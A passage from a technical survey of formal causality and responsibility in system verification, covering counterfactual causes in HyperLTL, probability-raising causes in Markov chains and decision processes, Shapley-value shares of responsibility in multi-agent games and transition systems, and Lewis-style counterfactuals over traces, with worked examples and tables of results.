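Coenen and colleagues prove that finding a cause reduces to checking a HyperLTL formula with one more switch between "for all" and "there is" than the original. They therefore limited their tool to formulas with only "for all" in front. The tool first collects the events that forced the machine to take the transitions it took and those that directly affect the formula. It then tries subsets of these events as causes, smallest first, and looks for resets only if reversing the inputs is not enough.

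They ran it on six counterexamples, using a laptop:

| System | Size of counterexample | Causes found | Time to find candidates | Time to find all causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine above | 10 | 2 | 19 ms | 55 ms |
| System that leaks a secret input | 35 | 8 | 292 ms | 798 ms |
| Leader and follower drones, first case | 24 | 5 | 33 ms | 367 ms |
| Leader and follower drones, second case | 18 | 3 | 31 ms | 256 ms |
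| Unfair arbiter, earlier version | 28 | 10 | 53 ms | 490 ms |
| Unfair arbiter | 72 | 24 | 70 ms | 1,480 ms |

The comparison was with HyperVis, a program that displays such counterexamples and highlights events based on the formula and the traces, without using the system model. On the small machine, it highlights the differing public outputs but misses h, which does not appear in the formula. In the last arbiter, it also misses a secret signal that is on in one trace and off in the other at the same step.

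These results show the value of consulting the system model more clearly than the value of resets, since most cases needed no resets. The examples are also small, and in the worst case the search for resets takes time exponential in the size of the system. An engineer given 24 causes for one counterexample still has to sort through them.

### Whether an intervention may break the system's rules

Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, explain the output of classifiers that predict the outcome of a business process from its events so far. Their model has one variable for each event, which may depend on all earlier events, and one for the classifier's prediction. Unlike some others, they allow only interventions that lead to traces the process could really produce. They know how the process works only from recorded traces, and the classifier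 was trained on such traces too.

On the small machine, this restriction would rule out the run in the last column. The smallest change to the inputs of the second trace that removes the violation would then be to remove both arrivals of h. So the same machine and the same pair of traces yield different causes:

- With resets, the first h alone is a cause.
- Without resets, the first h is a cause only together with the second.

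The first answer better explains what happened, since the machine ignored the second h. But an engineer who blocked only the first h would see the public outputs differ one step later, so the second answer is more useful for avoiding the violation by changing that trace's inputs. The right translation therefore depends on which of these the engineer is trying to do.

The restriction also makes large data sets manageable, because a simulator can supply the alternative traces and nobody has to write down the equations. Yaacov and colleagues tested their tool on 22 data sets from nine real event logs, with up to 130,000 traces in a data set and up to 1,800 events in a trace. Its explanations were generally more stable and shorter than those of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining machine-learning predictions, but this does not show that the reported events were the real causes.

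### Infinitely many variables

All these methods work with finite descriptions. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, studied models without that limit. Ordinary equations can then fail to determine a unique solution even if there is no cycle. For binary variables, the endless series of equations X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃ and so on has two solutions, all 0s and all 1s, because the chain of dependence has no end from which to start calculating.

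An infinite run in discrete steps avoids this problem if each step depends only on earlier ones, because the chain of dependence leads back to the first step. The problem remains in continuous time, because there are always other moments between any two. Modellers often approximate continuous time with small steps, but they then have to choose the step size, write new equations, and check that the answer does not depend on the step size.

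Peters and Halpern therefore replace equations with a direct mapping from each context and permitted intervention to the set of possible outcomes. The only general requirement is that the outcomes agree with the intervention. Such a model can represent differential equations and hybrid automata, which combine continuous change with switches between modes. But it need not correspond to a causal graph, so methods that rely on graphs no longer apply. Halpern's definition of a cause stays almost unchanged, except that the effect must be absent in at least one possible outcome of a permitted intervention.

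The minimality condition causes more trouble. In one of their examples, a room starts at 20 degrees and cools by 0.1 degrees per unit of time while the heater is off. The heater stays off until time 20, when the room reaches 18 degrees. If the heater had been on during any interval before then, the room would have been warmer at time 20, so its being off during that interval seems to be a cause of the temperature. But every interval contains shorter ones that pass the same test, so no interval is minimal enough to be a cause.

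In this case, the problem can be solved by counting the heater's being off at a single instant as a cause. If someone switched it on at that instant, it would stay on for a while in at least one possible outcome. This solution fails if the model permits interventions only on whole intervals, and Peters and Halpern did not settle on a general one. One option they mention is to allow a broader kind of cause, such as "there was some interval during which the heater was off".

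The same difficulty can arise in discrete time. For example, a system might answer each request with a grant and receive infinitely many requests. If the effect is that there are infinitely many grants, preventing it requires removing all but finitely many requests. Any set of removals that achieves this would still work with one fewer removal, so there is no minimal set. Coenen and colleagues avoid this problem by working on the repeating loop of the trace, where a change to one step recurs on every pass. Later definitions state the cause as a temporal formula instead of a set of events.

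## Probability-raising causes in Markov models, 2021 to 2025

The definitions so far mostly depend on whether the effect would have been absent without the cause. When chance affects what a system does, there may be no definite answer. A drone that crashes in turbulence might also have crashed in calm air, though that would have been less likely. Causality checking can calculate how likely each branch of a fault tree is, but it finds the causes without using probabilities. A group at the Technical University of Dresden instead defined a cause as something that makes its effect more likely.

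### The principle and its first use in temporal logic

The idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. C can be a cause of E only if

Pr(E | C) > Pr(E)

where Pr(E | C) is the probability of E given that C occurs. Comparing with Pr(E | ¬C), the probability of E when C does not occur, gives the same verdict, because Pr(E) is an average of the two. In their survey, Baier and colleagues point out that this inequality cannot tell a cause from its effect. Whenever C raises the probability of E, E also raises the probability of C. Definitions therefore add that the cause must come first.

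The simplest model with probabilities is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states and, for each state, a probability for every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, give a small chain that one can read as a pump working a single shift:

| First event | Probability | Probability of failure from there |
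|---|---|---|
| The pump overheats | 1/3 | 1 |
| The pump slows down | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| The pump fails without warning | 1/12 | already failed |
| The shift ends normally | 1/4 | 0 |

The overall probability of failure is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/4) + 1/12 = 1/2. Overheating raises it to 1, and slowing down lowers it to 1/4.

In 2009, Samantha Kleinberg and Bud Mishra used a probabilistic temporal logic to define "prima facie" causes in Markov chains. A set of states C is a prima facie cause of E if the system can reach C and E is more likely from every state in C than it was at the start. Overheating is therefore a prima facie cause of the pump's failure, and slowing down is not.

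### Causes as sets of executions

A third of the pump's failures happen without overheating, so a prima facie cause can miss much of its effect. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic causes in Markov chains*, require a cause to cover the effect as well. They choose a threshold p and define a p-cause as a set of finite executions, none of which is the beginning of another, that meets two conditions:

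- With probability 1, an execution that shows the effect begins with a member of the set.
- After each member of the set, the probability of the effect is at least p.

They describe the first condition as the counterfactual part of the definition, because the effect almost never occurs without the cause. The second condition expresses probability-raising if p is higher than the effect's overall probability. The definition is intended for early warning, where a program raises an alarm as soon as the execution so far belongs to the set.

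For the pump and p = 3/4, one p-cause contains three executions: the pump overheats, the pump slows down and then fails, and the pump fails without warning. Only the first execution gives warning. The set covers the other failures because the definition allows an execution that ends in the failure itself. This guarantees that a p-cause exists for every p but makes the first condition easy to meet.

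A chain usually has several p-causes. The earliest one, which Baier and colleagues call canonical, stops each execution at the first state from which the effect has probability p or more. To choose among p-causes, they attach a cost to each state, such as energy or time, and compare three totals:

- The expected cost is the average amount spent until there is an alarm or the system is safe.
- The partial expected cost counts only executions with an alarm, which suits cases where the response is expensive and watching is free.
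- The maximal cost is the most that the system can spend before an alarm.

Their algorithms turn the chain into a Markov decision process, in which an agent follows a policy to choose an action at each step, and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. When the effect has probability at least p, the agent can raise the alarm or continue. Otherwise, it must continue. Each policy corresponds to one p-cause, so known methods for finding a minimum-cost policy also find a minimum-cost p-cause.

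| | Total cost, never negative | Total cost, any values | Cost of the last state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Partial expected | pseudo-polynomial, PP-hard | PP-hard | polynomial time |
| Maximal | polynomial time | pseudo-polynomial | polynomial time |

A pseudo-polynomial algorithm is fast only if the costs are small numbers. PP-hard problems almost certainly have no polynomial-time algorithm.

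When costs are never negative, the canonical cause, which raises the alarm earliest, has the lowest expected cost and the lowest maximal cost. It does not always have the lowest partial expected cost. In one example, the system reaches a state from which the error has probability 7/8. The p-cause that minimizes partial expected cost raises the alarm there if the accumulated cost is at most three. Otherwise it waits, because the system has a 1/8 chance of becoming safe, in which case the accumulated cost no longer counts. This lowers the partial expected cost only from 512/1152 to 511/1152, and in seven out of eight cases where the p-cause waits, the error happens first. An engineer who uses this measure should therefore give the error state a high cost of its own.

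### Strict and global causes under every policy

Many systems combine chance with decisions by a controller or an environment, and in 2022 Baier and colleagues extended the principle to Markov decision processes. They assume that an execution ends when the effect occurs, so the cause has to come first. Both of their definitions also require that the system can reach each state in the set C without passing through another state in C. They differ in how they apply the inequality:

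- C is a strict cause if, for each state c in C and every policy that can reach c before the rest of C, Pr(E | c is the first state of C reached) > Pr(E).
- C is a global cause if, for every policy that can reach C, Pr(E | C) > Pr(E).

In the pump example, let C contain both overheating and slowing down. The system reaches C with probability 2/3, and reaches C and then fails with probability 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. The probability of failure given C is therefore (5/12)/(2/3) = 5/8, which is more than 1/2, so C is a global cause. It is not a strict cause, because slowing down on its own lowers the probability of failure to 1/4.

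A strict cause is always a global cause, and the two definitions agree when the cause is a single state. Baier and colleagues recommend the strict version for finding states that a system should avoid. The global version suits sets of states that someone has to judge as a whole. For example, readings from a sensor that measures only water flow cannot distinguish overheating from slowing down if both reduce the flow.

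The "every policy" requirement is strong. In one example, a system reaches a decision point with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends safely. At the decision point, a risky action leads to the effect half the time and to state c half the time, and c leads back to the decision point. A cautious action leads to the effect with probability 1/4. Under a policy that takes the risky action first and the cautious action after c, the effect has probability 1/4 after c but 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16 overall, so c is not a cause. A policy without memory cannot show this, because it behaves the same way before and after c.

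If some policy can avoid the effect completely after reaching a state c, then c is never a cause. An obviously dangerous state can therefore fail the test because a good controller could still prevent the effect. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that often no cause exists under their definitions. They suggest considering only policies that follow a given pattern of actions, which an investigator might take from a log.

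To check whether a single state c is a cause, the algorithm first computes w, the lowest probability of the effect after c under any policy. It then replaces everything after c with one step that leads to the effect with probability w, and computes q, the highest probability of the effect from the start. State c is a cause if q is below w and is not a cause if q is above w. If q equals w, c is a cause only if no policy that achieves q can reach c. Checking a strict cause means repeating this for each state.

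A global cause needs a different method because a dangerous state can offset a harmless one. The algorithm uses a variable for how often a policy takes each action in each state, and searches for values that violate the inequality. The inequality contains products of these variables, so the search is harder than a linear problem.

### How good a cause is

A set that meets one of the definitions may still predict the effect poorly or miss most of its occurrences. Baier and colleagues treat the cause as a test for the effect and evaluate it with measures borrowed from statistics. Precision is the probability that the effect follows, given that the cause occurs. Recall is the probability that the cause came first, given that the effect occurs. The coverage ratio is the probability that the effect occurs with the cause, divided by the probability that it occurs without the cause. The f-score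 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

| Cause of the pump's failure | Precision | Recall | Coverage ratio | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Overheating or slowing down | 5/8 | 5/6 | 5 | 0.71 |

The larger set covers more failures, but it also includes many slowdowns that do not lead to failure, so overheating alone has the higher f-score. The cause with the highest recall always has the highest coverage ratio too, because the ratio equals recall/(1 − recall).

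In a decision process, each measure takes its worst value over all policies. To compute the f-score, the algorithm restarts the process after each run until it reaches a correct alarm, a run in which the effect follows the cause. It finds X, the highest expected number of false alarms and missed effects before the first correct alarm. The f-score is 2/(X + 2). For the pump and the larger set, X is 4/5, which gives 5/7 or about 0.71, as in the table.

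Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022) extended this work in *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes*. The earlier paper showed that a program can check a global cause in polynomial space. The later one improved this result by placing the problem in coNP, which means that a program can quickly check a proposed proof that a candidate is not a global cause.

| | Is this set a cause? | Measure its quality | Find the best recall or coverage ratio | Find the best f-score |
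|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial space; polynomial time for chains |
| Global | coNP; polynomial time for chains | polynomial time | polynomial space, NP-hard | polynomial space, NP-hard |

To find the strict cause with the best recall, the algorithm collects every state that is a cause by itself and keeps those that the system can reach without first passing through another. This set does not always have the best f-score. In one example, choosing a later state raises precision from 3/4 to 1 without reducing recall. For global causes, the algorithm cannot check states one at a time, and deciding whether a global cause of a given quality exists is NP-complete even for Markov chains.

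The longer paper also allows effects that are properties of whole executions, such as infinitely many requests. Checking a strict cause is then in coNP too. When causes are also properties of executions, a global cause with the best recall may not exist, and the paper leaves open how to find the best f-score.

### Searching for actual causes in stochastic systems

The Dresden definitions compare the effect's probability after the cause with its overall probability, but they do not hold other circumstances fixed as Halpern and Pearl do. In 2017, the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn published a probabilistic extension of Halpern and Pearl's definition that does hold them fixed. Under his definition, the cause and effect must both occur, and the effect must be less likely in every alternative scenario that lacks the cause but has the same contingencies.

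*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) adapted this definition to Markov chains without cycles. Their program takes a chain and an effect and searches for the cause. It translates the conditions into a problem for an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic. The contingencies are a set of variables that must go through the same changes in the actual and alternative scenarios, though not necessarily at the same steps.

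To save time, the program can first merge similar states into groups. Since the states in a group may have different transition probabilities, the result is a Markov decision process whose choices represent this uncertainty. The program accepts a cause only if the lowest possible probability of the effect with the cause exceeds the highest possible probability without it. Any cause it accepts is also a cause in the original chain. If it finds no such cause, it splits a group and tries again. It can split either the group with the most available actions or the group whose probability of reaching the effect is most uncertain.

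The running example is a car that has to climb out of a valley. At the first step, noise sends it to one of two states with equal probability. Failure has probability 0.69 after the first state and 0.3 after the second. The researchers compare 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345 with 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and conclude that the first state is the cause. These products include the chance of reaching each state, so the same calculation could reject a state that usually leads to failure but is rarely reached. The paper's formula is different again and uses the probability of reaching the cause, which is 0.5. Comparing 0.69 with 0.3 directly, comparing the products and applying the formula all give the same result for the car, but they could disagree in other models.

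The experiments used simulations of the car, a lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot. For the largest chain of each type, the second rule for splitting groups gave these times, averaged over ten runs:

| System | States | Search without grouping | Search with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 27,547 | 18 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39 s | 10 s |
| F-16, reaching a speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
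| F-16, reaching an altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

The F-16 chains are smaller but took far longer, which the researchers attribute to their longer executions and fewer branches. Grouping did not always help. On a lunar lander chain with 5,670 states, the first rule took 19 seconds, compared with 7 without grouping. The simulators were deterministic until the researchers added noise with randomly generated probabilities, so the experiments are better evidence of the search's speed than of what makes real aircraft fail.

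In one F-16 run, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet. The program identified a state at 1,293 feet with a vertical force of −1.4 G as the cause. From that state, the aircraft was certain to exceed its G-force limit. The researchers explain that turbulence had made the aircraft climb too fast, so the autopilot corrected sharply. That explanation is more useful to an engineer than the state itself, because the state is already close to the failure.

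### Common sources and causes that lower the probability

One event can also raise the probability of another because both depend on a common source. Suppose an engine has low coolant half the time. The engine fails with probability 0.8 when coolant is low and 0.2 otherwise. A warning lamp comes on with probability 0.9 when coolant is low and 0.1 otherwise, and has no influence on the engine. The probability of failure is 0.5 overall and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 when the lamp is on. The lamp also comes on before the failure, so "lamp on" is a global cause.

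The lamp is not a strict cause if the states record the coolant level, because the engine fails with a probability of only 0.2 when the lamp is on and coolant is normal. But if the lamp came on only when coolant was low, it would pass the strict test too. Baier and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that hidden correlations can make probability-raising misleading, and they describe these causes as predictive. The lamp is a good predictor of engine failure, although disconnecting it would not prevent the failure.

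Rafieioskouei and colleagues try to separate causes from correlated symptoms by holding contingencies fixed. With coolant held low, failure has probability 0.8 whether the lamp is on or off, so the lamp is not a cause. However, under the arithmetic used in their car example, the comparison would be between 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the lamp would still count as a cause. The method also works only if the model includes the coolant level and the analyst thinks to hold it fixed.

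Conversely, probability-raising misses causes that make their effects less likely. Suppose that if the weak dam's gate is shut in the rain, the dam bursts and floods the town with probability 0.9. Opening the gate prevents a burst and always floods the field, but the released water also reaches the town with probability 0.1. When it does, opening the gate caused the town to flood, despite having made that much less likely. Fenton-Glynn's definition can identify this cause if the analyst holds fixed that the dam did not burst, because the town would then have stayed dry with the gate shut.

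For a requirement to do no worse than inaction, the lower probability is the relevant fact. Baier and colleagues show how to test an action in this way by making two copies of the model, one in which the controller must take the action in a given state and one in which it cannot, and selecting between them with a fair coin toss. The action raises the probability of the effect if the start of the first copy is a strict cause. In the floodgate example, the town floods with probability 0.1 in the first copy and 0.5 overall, so opening the gate does not raise the risk to the town. By the same test, it does raise the risk to the field. As with causality checking, the separate results do not show which flood matters more.

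## Sharing responsibility among agents and states, 2019 to 2026

A Markov decision process has one agent, whose actions have random outcomes. Many systems have several agents that choose independently, such as two cars at a junction, and a failure may depend on what all of them did. A common model for these systems is the concurrent game structure, in which every agent picks one of its available actions at the same time in each state. The combination of actions determines the next state or, in a stochastic game, the probabilities of the next states. Each agent follows a policy, which game theorists call a strategy.

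A group of agents, or coalition, can prevent an outcome if its members have policies that together rule it out no matter what the other agents do. Definitions of responsibility for games start from the set of coalitions that had this power.

### Power before the play and responsibility after it

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) represents games as trees in which players move one after another. An information set groups states that a player cannot tell apart, and the player must make the same choice in all of them. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves, by having one player move second without knowing what the first did.

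In one of their examples, player 1 chooses between two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each secretly choose a side of a coin. In mode B, a coin toss picks one side, and player 3 sees the result before choosing a side. The bad outcome is that the two sides differ. Three definitions each pick out the smallest coalitions that meet a condition:

- **Forward responsibility:** before the play starts, the coalition has policies that prevent the outcome in every play. Players 1 and 3 can do this by choosing mode B and copying the toss. Players 2 and 3 can do it by agreeing on a side for mode A and copying the toss in mode B.
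- **Strategic backward responsibility:** at some point in the observed play, the coalition could still have guaranteed prevention, using only what its members knew. After a mismatch in mode B, player 3 alone is responsible.
- **Causal backward responsibility:** the coalition could have prevented the outcome if the other players had kept to their policies and chance had made the same choices. After a mismatch in mode A, player 2 alone meets this condition, and so does player 3, because either could have chosen the other side. Neither could have known that this would help, so neither is strategically responsible alone.

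In their survey, Baier and colleagues associate forward definitions with system design and backward ones with inspection after a failure. The forward and strategic definitions are closely linked. If players remember their own moves and observations, a coalition can prevent the outcome exactly when it contains a strategically responsible coalition for every play that ends badly.

The causal version is a but-for test that holds the other players' policies fixed, not their actions. This changes the verdict in the example where an assassin poisons the coffee only if the bodyguard has added an antidote. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. In the game, the assassin's policy stays the same, so without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the bodyguard alone is not responsible for the survival.

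The drawback is that the test no longer distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Neither could have saved the bottle alone, so only the two together are responsible. Baier and colleagues accept this because nobody decided that Billy's rock would miss, and they note that we would hold two assassins responsible whichever bullet arrived first. That is reasonable for people who made the same choice, but an engineer who wants to know which of two faults shut down a machine still needs the distinction.

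In 2019, Vahid Yazdanpanah, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues defined forward and backward responsibility for concurrent games with imperfect information. According to Baier and colleagues, the backward definition requires an alternative policy to work only from the actual state of the play, not from every state the agents could not distinguish from it. An agent could then be responsible after one play but not another, despite acting the same way on the same knowledge. If two players each secretly choose a side of a coin and their choices differ, the second player is responsible under the 2019 definition but the first is not. Under the 2021 definitions, both are causally responsible, but neither is strategically responsible alone.

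### Dividing an outcome into shares

Coalitions do not yet tell us how much responsibility each member has. For that, most of this work uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a group achieves together. Let v(J) be the value of coalition J. The players join one at a time in random order, and each player's share is the average amount by which its arrival raises the value. For n players, the share of player i is

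Σ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)!/n! × (v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J))

where the sum covers every coalition J without i, and |J| is the number of its members.

In the coin game, v(J) is 1 if J contains a responsible coalition and 0 otherwise. Under the forward definition, player 3 raises the value from 0 to 1 by joining after at least one other player, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Player 1 does so only in the order 3, 1, 2.

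| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic, after a mismatch in mode A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic, after a mismatch in mode B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal, after a mismatch in mode A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last row assumes that player 3 would have copied the toss in mode B, so player 1 could also have prevented the mismatch by changing the mode.

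These shares add up to 1, unlike the 1/(k + 1) degrees of responsibility. For example, after a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a causal share of 1/6 but a degree of responsibility of 1.

Baier and colleagues prove that checking whether a coalition is responsible takes time polynomial in the size of the game, whereas the same question for a combination of events is D₁ᴾ-complete under Halpern's 2015 definition. This comparison makes games look easier than they are, because translating a causal model with n two-valued variables into a game tree by their method produces 2ⁿ endings. Computing a player's share of responsibility is harder than checking a coalition, and belongs to #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than just finding one.

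### Two cars in the snow

The forward and strategic definitions count a coalition as able to prevent an outcome only if it can guarantee that the outcome won't happen. On a slippery road, braking may fail, so no coalition of drivers can guarantee that there will be no crash. All the shares of responsibility would then be 0, even if nobody tried to brake.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses probabilities instead. In its example, two cars approach a snowy junction. Car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 if it brakes, and car 2 with probability 0.6. They crash unless at least one stops, and in fact neither brakes.

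The value of a coalition is the lowest possible probability of a crash when its members keep to their actual policies and all other agents do their best to prevent one:

- Both cars keep to not braking: 1.
- Only car 1 does, so car 2 brakes: 0.6.
- Only car 2 does, so car 1 brakes: 0.2.
- Neither does, so both brake: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

There are two orders in which the cars can join:

| Order | Car 1 adds | Car 2 adds |
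|---|---|---|
| Car 1 first | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Car 2 first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The shares add up to 0.88. Neither car is responsible for the other 0.12, because a crash would have had that probability even if both had braked. Car 1 has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping but did not brake. If braking always stopped car 2, the shares would be 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2.

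The same calculation gives shares for the other combinations of actions:

| Which cars brake | Probability of a crash | Share of car 1 | Share of car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Car 1 only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Car 2 only | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows a limit of the method. Suppose car 1 brakes but slides into the junction, and car 2 hits it without braking. Once car 1 has slid, braking would have given car 2 a 0.4 chance of avoiding the crash. Car 2's share is only 0.08, because the calculation also counts the 80% of cases in which car 1 stops. The measure depends on the policies and not on the random outcomes in the particular crash, although Mu and Najib call it retrospective.

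Only the Shapley value satisfies all of a short list of axioms for dividing a total, three of which matter most here. Under efficiency, the shares add up to the avoidable part of the probability, which is 0.88 for the two cars. Under symmetry, agents that make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares. Under the null-player axiom, an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing.

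An agent's share can fall when the outcome becomes broader, so the monotonicity that Mu and Najib also claim does not hold in general. If the gate of the weak dam stays shut in the rain, the town floods with probability 0.9 and the field stays dry. If the controller opens the gate, the field certainly floods. The controller's share for "the field floods" is 1 − 0 = 1, but its share for "the field or the town floods" is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Mu and Najib's proof assumes that larger coalition values always mean larger shares, but a share depends on differences between values.

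Mu and Najib build these shares of responsibility into a logic, PATL-SR, in which a designer can require, for example, that a car's share of responsibility for a crash stay below 0.3. Checking such a formula takes polynomial memory (the class PSPACE), even though n agents can form 2ⁿ coalitions, because the program can deal with the coalitions one at a time. Once a coalition's policies are fixed, the rest of the game is a Markov decision process, and known algorithms can find the lowest probability of the outcome. The result covers memoryless policies, but Mu and Najib acknowledge that requirements with a deadline may need policies that remember the past.

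Agents could also consider their shares of responsibility when choosing what to do. Mu and Najib give each agent a utility equal to its expected payoff minus λ times its share, where λ sets the weight of responsibility. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. They report that finding one also takes polynomial memory if the outcome is that the system reaches, or never reaches, certain states.

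In the car example, λ is 10. Car 1 gets 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, car 2 gets 1 and 3, and a crash reduces their payoffs by 3 and 1 respectively. The paper derives braking probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625 from a formula in which the cars never crash if neither brakes, which contradicts its own example. With the shares in the table, car 1 always brakes and car 2 never does. Not braking gives car 2 an expected payoff of 2.8 and a penalty of 0.8, so its utility is 2, compared with 0.88 for braking. Car 2 would brake only if λ exceeded 24, because its brakes are so poor that using them makes little difference.

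### States and components as players

Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, divide responsibility for a model checker's counterexample among states rather than agents. They treat each state of a system without probabilities as a player that chooses the next state. To find the value of a set C of states, they "engrave" the counterexample, which means that states on it must make the same choices they made there, except for those in C, which can choose freely. C has value 1 if it can then make the system meet its requirement, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value converts these values into each state's share of responsibility.

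This leaves open how states outside both C and the counterexample behave. In the optimistic version they help C, and in the pessimistic version they work against it. The optimistic version gives shares only to states on the counterexample, and it is easier to compute:

| Requirement | Optimistic: does a state have any share? | Optimistic: how large is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never reach a bad state | polynomial time | polynomial time |
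| Eventually reach a good state | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Reach good states infinitely often | polynomial time | in #P |
| Parity, a more general class | in NP | in #P |

In the pessimistic version, the first question is NP-complete and the second #P-complete for all four types of requirement.

Most states in a large system have no share. The researchers' tool therefore starts with large blocks of states, finds which blocks matter, and splits those until each contains a single state. It then has to try coalitions only of the states that remain. They stopped each run after 60 seconds:

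| Model | States | Players | Players with a share | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway station | 84 | 27 | 24 | 25.9 s | 7.7 s |
| Dining philosophers | 36 | 22 | 22 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Generals agreeing on an attack | 60 | 38 | 20 | stopped | 1.0 s |
| Medical laboratory | 1,715,201 | 53 | 2 | stopped | 23.1 s |
| Artificial "clouds" model | 999,002 | 332,999 | 1 | stopped | 1.7 s |

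Refinement does not help with the dining philosophers model because every player has a share of the responsibility. Two stress tests with only 41 states timed out even with refinement, so the number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The laboratory model was manageable partly because its players were whole groups of states.

In *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024) call such groups actors and describe forming them by program module, variable value, or action. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of actors but only linearly with the number of states. They analyzed models of up to 500,000 states with seven actors.

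Grouping can also make the answer more informative. If states are the players in the two machines with the trace {a, b}{fail}^ω, the starting state gets all the responsibility in both, because it is the only state with a choice. If the players are instead separate modules that decide whether to send a and b, all the responsibility goes to a's module in the first machine and b's module in the second.

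In a test on a protocol that resends lost messages, the sender's "waiting for acknowledgement" location had a 2/3 share of the responsibility. This was puzzling, since the sender has no choices there. When the researchers also distinguished the locations of the transmission channel, the responsibility moved to the points where the channel starts transmitting and may lose a message. The first result was therefore a clue to the fault, although it placed responsibility on the wrong component.

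A module's share of responsibility depends heavily on how the engineer writes the model. To separate the modules, the method adds a scheduler that decides which one acts next. In the original model of the dining philosophers, who compete for forks, the scheduler had all the responsibility, because choosing an action also settled which fork a philosopher took. Giving each philosopher a separate step for choosing a fork split the responsibility equally between the scheduler and the modules. A similar change to a model with three generals reduced the scheduler's share from 1 to 0.08.

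### Unavoidable outcomes, absent agents and blame

Sometimes no single agent could have prevented an outcome. After an 11–0 vote, six voters would have had to switch to change the result, but the Shapley value still gives each of the eleven a causal share of 1/11. If the agents could not have done better even by acting together, every share is 0, which is called a responsibility void. For example, if two cars both brake and still crash, neither has a share. That seems right for the drivers, but the void may only mean that the model leaves someone out, such as whoever decided not to grit the road.

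The calculation for the cars also assumes that agents outside a coalition would have done their best to prevent the crash. Car 1's share of 0.64 includes 0.24 from the order in which car 2 brakes. If car 2's driver would never have braked, only the other order describes car 1's real situation, where its failure to brake raised the probability of a crash by 0.8. Mu and Najib justify the assumption by treating the crash as an outcome the agents would, in hindsight, have preferred to avoid. The assumption suits drivers who share that preference better than it suits a system that includes an attacker.

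The ability to prevent an outcome is also different from moral blame. Mu and Najib do not claim to formalize moral responsibility, and Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness" because their definitions leave out values and intentions. For example, if car 1's owner replaced its brakes with ones as poor as car 2's, car 1's share of responsibility when neither car brakes would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, but a court would probably blame the owner more.

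The shares also differ from the rule that a controller must do no worse than inaction, because they compare the controller's policy with the best one available. Inaction can therefore have a share too. In the earlier example of the weak dam, opening the gate reduces the probability that the town floods from 0.9 to 0.1. A controller that leaves the gate shut has a share of 0.8 in the flood, even though it satisfies the rule about inaction.

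## Counterfactual conditionals, from Lewis in 1973 to temporal logic

Checking whether a controller did worse than inaction requires knowing what would have happened if it had done nothing. In 1973, David Lewis, the philosopher whose ideas underlie Groce's comparison of program runs, published an influential analysis of counterfactual conditionals, which are sentences such as "if A had been true, B would have been true." On his account, this sentence holds if B is true in all the worlds most similar to ours among those where A is true. "If A had been true, B might have been true" holds if B is true in at least one of those most similar worlds.

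*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) applies Lewis's analysis to traces. The worlds are the traces a system can produce, and the antecedent and consequent are temporal formulas. In the paper's example, an elevator serves three floors, and in the observed trace it moves forever between the bottom and the middle. "If it had at some point gone up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor" is true. With the same antecedent, "it would have been at the top two steps after the start" is false, because the two moves could have come later, but it is true if "would" is replaced with "might".

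### Which of two traces is closer

The verdicts depend on a similarity relation. A common one for traces compares sets of changes, where a change is an input whose value at some step differs from the observed trace:

T₁ is at least as close as T₂ if changes(T₁) ⊆ changes(T₂)

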